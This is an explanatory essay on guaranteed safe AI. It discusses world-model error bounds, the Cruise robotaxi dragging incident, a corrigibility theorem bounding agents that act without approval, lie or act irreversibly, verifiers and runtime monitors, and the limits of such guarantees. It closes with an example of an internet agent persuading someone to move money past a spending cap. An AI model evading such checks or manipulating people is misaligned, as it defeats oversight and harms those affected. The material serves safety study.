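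Cao and Bansal's theorem limits how often the error exceeds the radius, but the limit is even weaker for the real arm than for the simulated one. In a 10-second run, the error may exceed the radius in up to 56% of the steps, and this limit holds with only 75% confidence. Even full **coverage**, with every error inside the radius, wouldn't guarantee safety. The radius allows for an error in the next code, but the safety score depends on everything that happens afterwards, and the filter learned that score inside the same world model. If the model wrongly treats a code as safe, the filter can let the robot continue even when it has located the robot exactly.

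The filter also works only if errors occur before the accident. The car drove through the slippery zone for some time before it reached the obstacle, so the filter had time to react. On the ramp, slow driving produces no errors, so the radius shrinks, and the first large error comes when the pod is already falling.

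## What a deployed system must satisfy for the bound to apply

When an accident comes without warning, the warehouse's owners depend on what they proved beforehand, and a proof applies to the real warehouse only if its assumptions hold there.

A deployed system must meet five conditions for the harm-event bound to apply. The model's states must be able to represent the harm and must include everything that affects it. The dynamics must stay the same after release. The limit on the model's error must hold in every situation the policy can reach, and the run must have a limited length.

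### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around proofs of this kind. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable. A **verifier** then uses the world model to prove that the AI meets the specification, or to put an upper limit on the probability that it fails to. Every output has to pass the verifier before it can affect anything, so the AI can remain a black box.

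Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give this kind of assurance, and compare AI with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. They also rank kinds of world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions are implicit in the training data |
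| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which developers test against models written by people |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification holds in every possible world |

The Dreamer and video models in the earlier sections are at level 1. "Sound" at level 4 means the model may be vague but never wrong. For example, a model that only bounds a pod's lean between 0 and 3 degrees is sound if the lean always stays within that range, and the verifier must then check the whole range.

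According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if a model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proven safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1−ε)^n. This is the harm-event bound for a harm that has probability zero in the model. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in 100,000. Because the proof establishes that the policy is safe in the model, all the remaining risk comes from the model and the specification.

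### Harm the model can express

Suppose the owners specify that no pod may lean more than 20 degrees. A policy optimized for speed could learn to brake so hard that boxes slide off an upright pod onto a worker. This could happen even if the model predicted every pod's tilt exactly and the proof was valid. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

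The owners can test a specification against accident records by checking, for every known accident and near miss, whether the model's states would differ at all from those of a harmless run. They can also write several definitions of harm and look for runs that are harmful under some definitions but not others. Dalrymple and colleagues think AI systems could help with this search. Both checks can find only harms that someone has already suffered or imagined.

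For some systems, nobody knows how to write the specification. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the user's life, and people disagree about borderline cases.

### A pedestrian missing from the state

Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. A road accident in San Francisco shows how serious it can be to leave out such information.

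Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) recounts how, on October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi also hit her. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarizes the findings of Exponent, an engineering firm. The woman fell out of view of the car's lidar, a laser sensor, and the left wheel ran over her before the car stopped. The software classified the frontal impact as a side collision. Instead of staying stopped, the car drove about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour to pull over, dragging her underneath. The software had also failed to detect that the car was already in the lane next to the curb. The woman survived with severe injuries.

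In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the safety engineer Philip Koopman explains that the software lost track of the pedestrian after the other car hit her. When it started to pull over, it no longer took into account that the robotaxi had just run over someone. It didn't detect her under the car, although part of her legs was in a camera's view. Koopman's longer account, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), adds that pulling over was designed to make the situation safer.

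Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite the accident as an example of a deployed system acting on incorrect dynamics. Koopman's account suggests that the error was in the car's estimate of the state instead. If nobody is under the car, pulling over slowly is sensible, and a model could predict the result perfectly. A test of one-step predictions from correctly labelled states would therefore miss the problem. The car followed a routine procedure in a rare situation that its software had misjudged, so the failure didn't require an optimizer to search for a flaw.

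The accident is also a warning that backup policies, which many safety designs rely on, are safe only in the states their designers had in mind. Koopman suggests precautions that don't require a better model. After a crash with a pedestrian, the car could have waited for a person to confirm remotely that it was safe to move, or Cruise could have kept a safety driver on board. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the remote assistance staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately.

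Developers can look for missing variables by testing whether anything outside the model's state improves its predictions. If a pod's last minute of movement helps to predict whether it will fall, the state is incomplete. The test can't reveal a variable that never changed in the data. The test also has to cover the choices the policy will make. Suppose one pod in 1,000 has a loose bolt and topples at half the corners it takes. A model that gives every pod a risk of 0.0005 per corner is right on average. But if the optimized policy selects pods near the packing stations, and those are old pods with loose bolts, the real risk is 50% per corner.

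### Dynamics that stay the same

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without needing a test driver to intervene. By the rule of three, its failure rate is at most three per million miles, with 95% confidence. But if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, that figure may no longer hold. Deployment itself would cause this change, so no test before release could have measured it. Dalrymple and colleagues say we should assume that such shifts will happen, because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

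Under this proposal, the model specifies a set of things people might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier checks the policy against every one of them. In the warehouse, the model could allow a worker to step out of any aisle at any moment, at up to 2 metres per second. If the robot needs 1.5 seconds to notice and stop, the worker can cover 3 metres before it does. The robot must then keep at least 3 metres, plus its own stopping distance, from any place where a worker could appear, or move slowly enough to be harmless. The guarantee still holds if the workers' habits change, as long as nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second. In narrow aisles, though, the robot would have to move very slowly.

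Other changes require checks during operation. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains that a vehicle validated under certain conditions must keep checking whether those conditions still hold, for example when visibility or sensor confidence drops. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a trusted backup if they diverge. They note that switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic wouldn't be safe.

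Monitors work best for changes that affect common events. If the floor gets slicker, every stop takes longer, and a monitor can detect this within minutes. A change in the accident rate is much harder to detect. Suppose the chance of toppling a pod rises from 0.001 to 0.002 per second across a fleet. Gathering 20-to-1 evidence for the higher rate takes about 7,700 seconds of driving on average, and about 15 pods fall in that time.

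### An error limit wherever the policy can go

Wang and colleagues reviewed 163 works, covering research available through September 2026, and concluded that predictive accuracy alone isn't enough to infer that a world model is safe. They separate four levels of evidence: how well the model predicts, what a planner does with the predictions, what happens when the robot carries out the plan, and whether safety lasts through months of operation and updates. Good results at one level don't imply good results at the next. One study they cover found that a model's one-step accuracy need not correlate with how well an agent performs using it. Wang and colleagues also note that a model's confidence may be right on average but wrong for the plans an optimizer selects.

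They propose looking for **decision-critical errors**, which change a safety-relevant decision, such as whether a plan is allowed or which plan is safest. At the corner in the first section, the model gave toppling a probability of 0.0005 instead of 0.001. If the owners forbid any manoeuvre with a risk above 0.0008, this error is decision-critical because the planner will allow a manoeuvre it should reject. An error of the same size that only shifted probability between rounding the corner and stopping short wouldn't affect that decision. The idea is useful, but finding these errors requires a better reference model or real trials. Wang and colleagues report that few studies trace a prediction through to its consequences.

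Developers can at least search a model for the failures it does contain. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) does this for video models that turn random noise into a predicted video, where the choice of noise determines which possible future appears. The method adjusts the noise step by step until the video shows an event described in words, such as "the coffee beans spill". A vision-language model scores each attempt, and a second score keeps the noise statistically typical, because unusual noise produces impossible videos.

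Ordinary predictions revealed 54% of 100 recorded robot manipulation failures, while steered predictions revealed 94%. The method also kept false alarms low in a toy driving task with known dynamics. Seo and colleagues then retrained a robot policy, giving a tenth of the usual weight to successful demonstrations for which a steered prediction showed failure. The policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71%. These results are strong evidence that ordinary sampling misses many failures the model already represents.

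The search can't find failures that the model doesn't represent. Seo and colleagues tried to steer a driving model that had not been trained on collisions, and this produced fewer convincing collisions than random sampling from a model that had. A search of the first section's ramp model would find no toppling, because that model gives toppling a probability of zero. The owners also can't learn how probable a failure is just by finding it, and they would need that probability to bound the risk.

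To certify an error limit everywhere, developers need either a physical argument that covers all cases or a set of situations small enough to test. Testing alone requires an impractical amount of data for rare events. Shrinking the set is usually easier, for example by using a motor that can't exceed a certain speed.

### A safety theorem with a uniform premise

The same premise can appear in theorems about rewards. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) studies **corrigibility**, the property that an agent lets people correct it or shut it down. The agent's reward is a weighted sum of five parts, which reward, in descending order of weight, deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Nayebi proves an upper bound on the probability that, over T rounds, the agent acts without approval,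 lies or does something irreversible.

The paper's abstract describes each part as learned to a small mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires the learned total reward to be within ε of the true one for every possible history. A small average error would allow a large error in the situation where someone reaches for the off switch. Nayebi concludes that the remaining challenge is the ordinary machine-learning problem of data coverage and generalization. That is a fair description, but the bound on every history is the theorem's hardest premise, and it still has to be established.

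The bound has the form

P(failure) ≤ (ε_plan + 4ε/(1−γ)) · C · (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

where ε_plan is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one, and C shrinks as the gaps between the weights widen. The last factor grows quickly with T because a violation in a late round costs the agent little discounted reward, so even a small error can make it worthwhile.

The gaps must also outweigh everything the agent could gain later. Nayebi's appendix shows that this requires a γ below 1/3 at best, unless the designers clip the rewards. The order of the weights makes the condition stricter, because the first four add up to more than four times the fourth, which by the theorem's definitions pushes γ below 1/9. Such an agent gives little weight to anything beyond its next action. With γ = 0.05 and five rounds, the last factor is about 168,000. If the total reward lies between −1 and 1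 and ε is 0.001, the limit on the probability of failure exceeds 2,800 even for a perfect planner, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The theorem is more useful as a design argument for separating safety from task reward than as a source of numerical limits.

### A run of limited length

Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a given program ever stops. The check becomes feasible over a fixed number of steps, a case Nayebi calls a "decidable island". The check still requires a complete description of the environment that a computer can run, which for a physical system means a world model.

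Dalrymple and colleagues suggest releasing an AI system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This makes each proof easier, but renewal alone doesn't stop risk from accumulating. If the model's error is at most one in a million per step, and the system takes one step per second, a 1,000-second run adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the probability of harm. The bound rises to 2.8 points over an eight-hour shift and 99.9 points over 250 shifts, however often the owners renew the approval. Renewal lowers the total only if someone reduces the error or the danger between runs, for example by correcting the model or tightening bolts.

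The length of the horizon matters less if the model's error has a hard limit. If the robot can never stray from its predicted path by more than its safety margin, a run of any length is safe.

### The dispute over the guarantee

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that its guarantees are only as good as the world model. They doubt that anyone can build a model of an open-ended setting that covers everything that might happen without being so conservative that it rules out everything useful. Their hardest example is an AI that talks to people and might manipulate them. Ruling that out would require a sound model of human psychology and a formal definition of manipulation, and nobody knows how to write either. They also accuse advocates of using closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, then switching to general-purpose AI to argue that it matters. Some critics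 add that monitoring the system would be pointless if the guarantee were real, and that they have seen papers but no convincing demonstration.

Proponents reply that a model can be imprecise as long as it is sound. For example, to guarantee that a virus can't infect people, they would reject any virus with a protein that could help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a human body. They accept that this would also rule out some useful gene therapies. They agree that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. They recommend it for software, power grids and supply chains, and expect many narrow applications to add up to broad protection. They see monitoring as an additional safeguard, and think the field is too young for the lack of demonstrations to count heavily against it.

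More generally, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that stating them in a world model at least lets others challenge them. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to check such plans.

The point about explicit assumptions is good, and it also answers the objection to monitoring, since a monitor can check whether the assumptions still hold. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker, because a verifier needs a model that covers every plan the AI might propose, while an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way. An AI's ability to predict the world also doesn't give people a model they can audit. The two sides agree about chatbots more than the tone of the dispute suggests. The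 open question is how much valuable or dangerous activity takes place in domains that people can model soundly.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has put money into this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally led. The programme's Technical Area 2 was meant to develop a general-purpose workflow for using AI with such guarantees. The second phase of Technical Area 2 would run from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027, according to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*.

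ARIA cancelled that phase shortly before applications closed. In an interview on November 28, 2025, ARIA (2025) said it would probably have selected no team. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable than before because the programme now expected frontier AI models to gain many of the necessary capabilities anyway.

The programme has continued, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes expanding Technical Area 1, which builds tools for modelling and verification, and shifting Technical Area 3, which covers applications, towards cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, now directs the programme and wrote the second version of its thesis, *Safeguarded AI*.

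Cybersecurity fits the five premises better than most physical applications, because engineers can know a program's states and rules exactly. But a model of the program can still omit the hardware it runs on, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

### A fenced floor and the open internet

Suppose the owners move the warehouse robot to a fenced floor that nobody may enter while the robot is running, and opening the gate cuts the power. A general-purpose AI agent, by comparison, browses the web, writes code and sends emails for its users.

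| Premise | Robot on a fenced floor | Agent on the internet |
|---|---|---|
| The states can express the harm | A pod or robot reaches the fence, which is a matter of geometry | Fraud, leaked secrets and manipulation have no agreed formal definition |
| The states leave out nothing that matters | Staff weigh every pod and check its bolts before it enters | Other people's intentions and computers are mostly hidden |
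| The dynamics stay the same | Nobody is inside, and staff measure the floor's friction daily | People and attackers adapt to the agent, and websites change constantly |
| The error limit holds everywhere | Hardware limits the robot's speed and area, so staff can test the extremes | Anyone can create a new situation by publishing a web page |
| The run has a limited length | The shift ends with the robot parked | Emails and published code have effects after the task ends |

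For the robot, the owners can do better than the harm-event bound. Suppose it can't exceed 1 metre per second, and pods are 2 metres tall. Even on a floor as slippery as ice, with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a pod slides about half a metre before it stops. If the robot always stays 3 metres from the fence, a falling pod can't reach anyone outside, and the fence stops loose boxes. This argument doesn't use the model's probabilities, so it holds even if the model is wrong about every fall. The distance and the fence protect people outside, but pods inside can still topple.

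The remaining risk to people comes mainly from possible failures of the safeguards. If the gate switch works in 3,000 tests, the owners can be 95% confident that it fails at most once in 1,000 uses. At ten seconds each, the tests take about a working day. A second switch with the same record would reduce the risk much further, unless something they share, such as a cable, could make both fail.

Nobody can do the same for everything the internet agent might cause. Even if its model of the internet had a uniform error of 0.001, the agent could still have a 63% probability of doing harm during a task of 1,000 actions. In practice, nobody could measure the error, because there is no list of the situations the agent might face.

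The agent's operators can still guarantee some narrow limits. For example, they could keep the payment key in a small, verified program that blocks any payment that would bring total spending above $100. This limit holds whatever the agent does and whatever websites it visits, so the operators don't need a model of the internet. They only need the program to be correct and the hardware to be free of tampering. But the agent could still send an email that persuades someone else to transfer $10,000.
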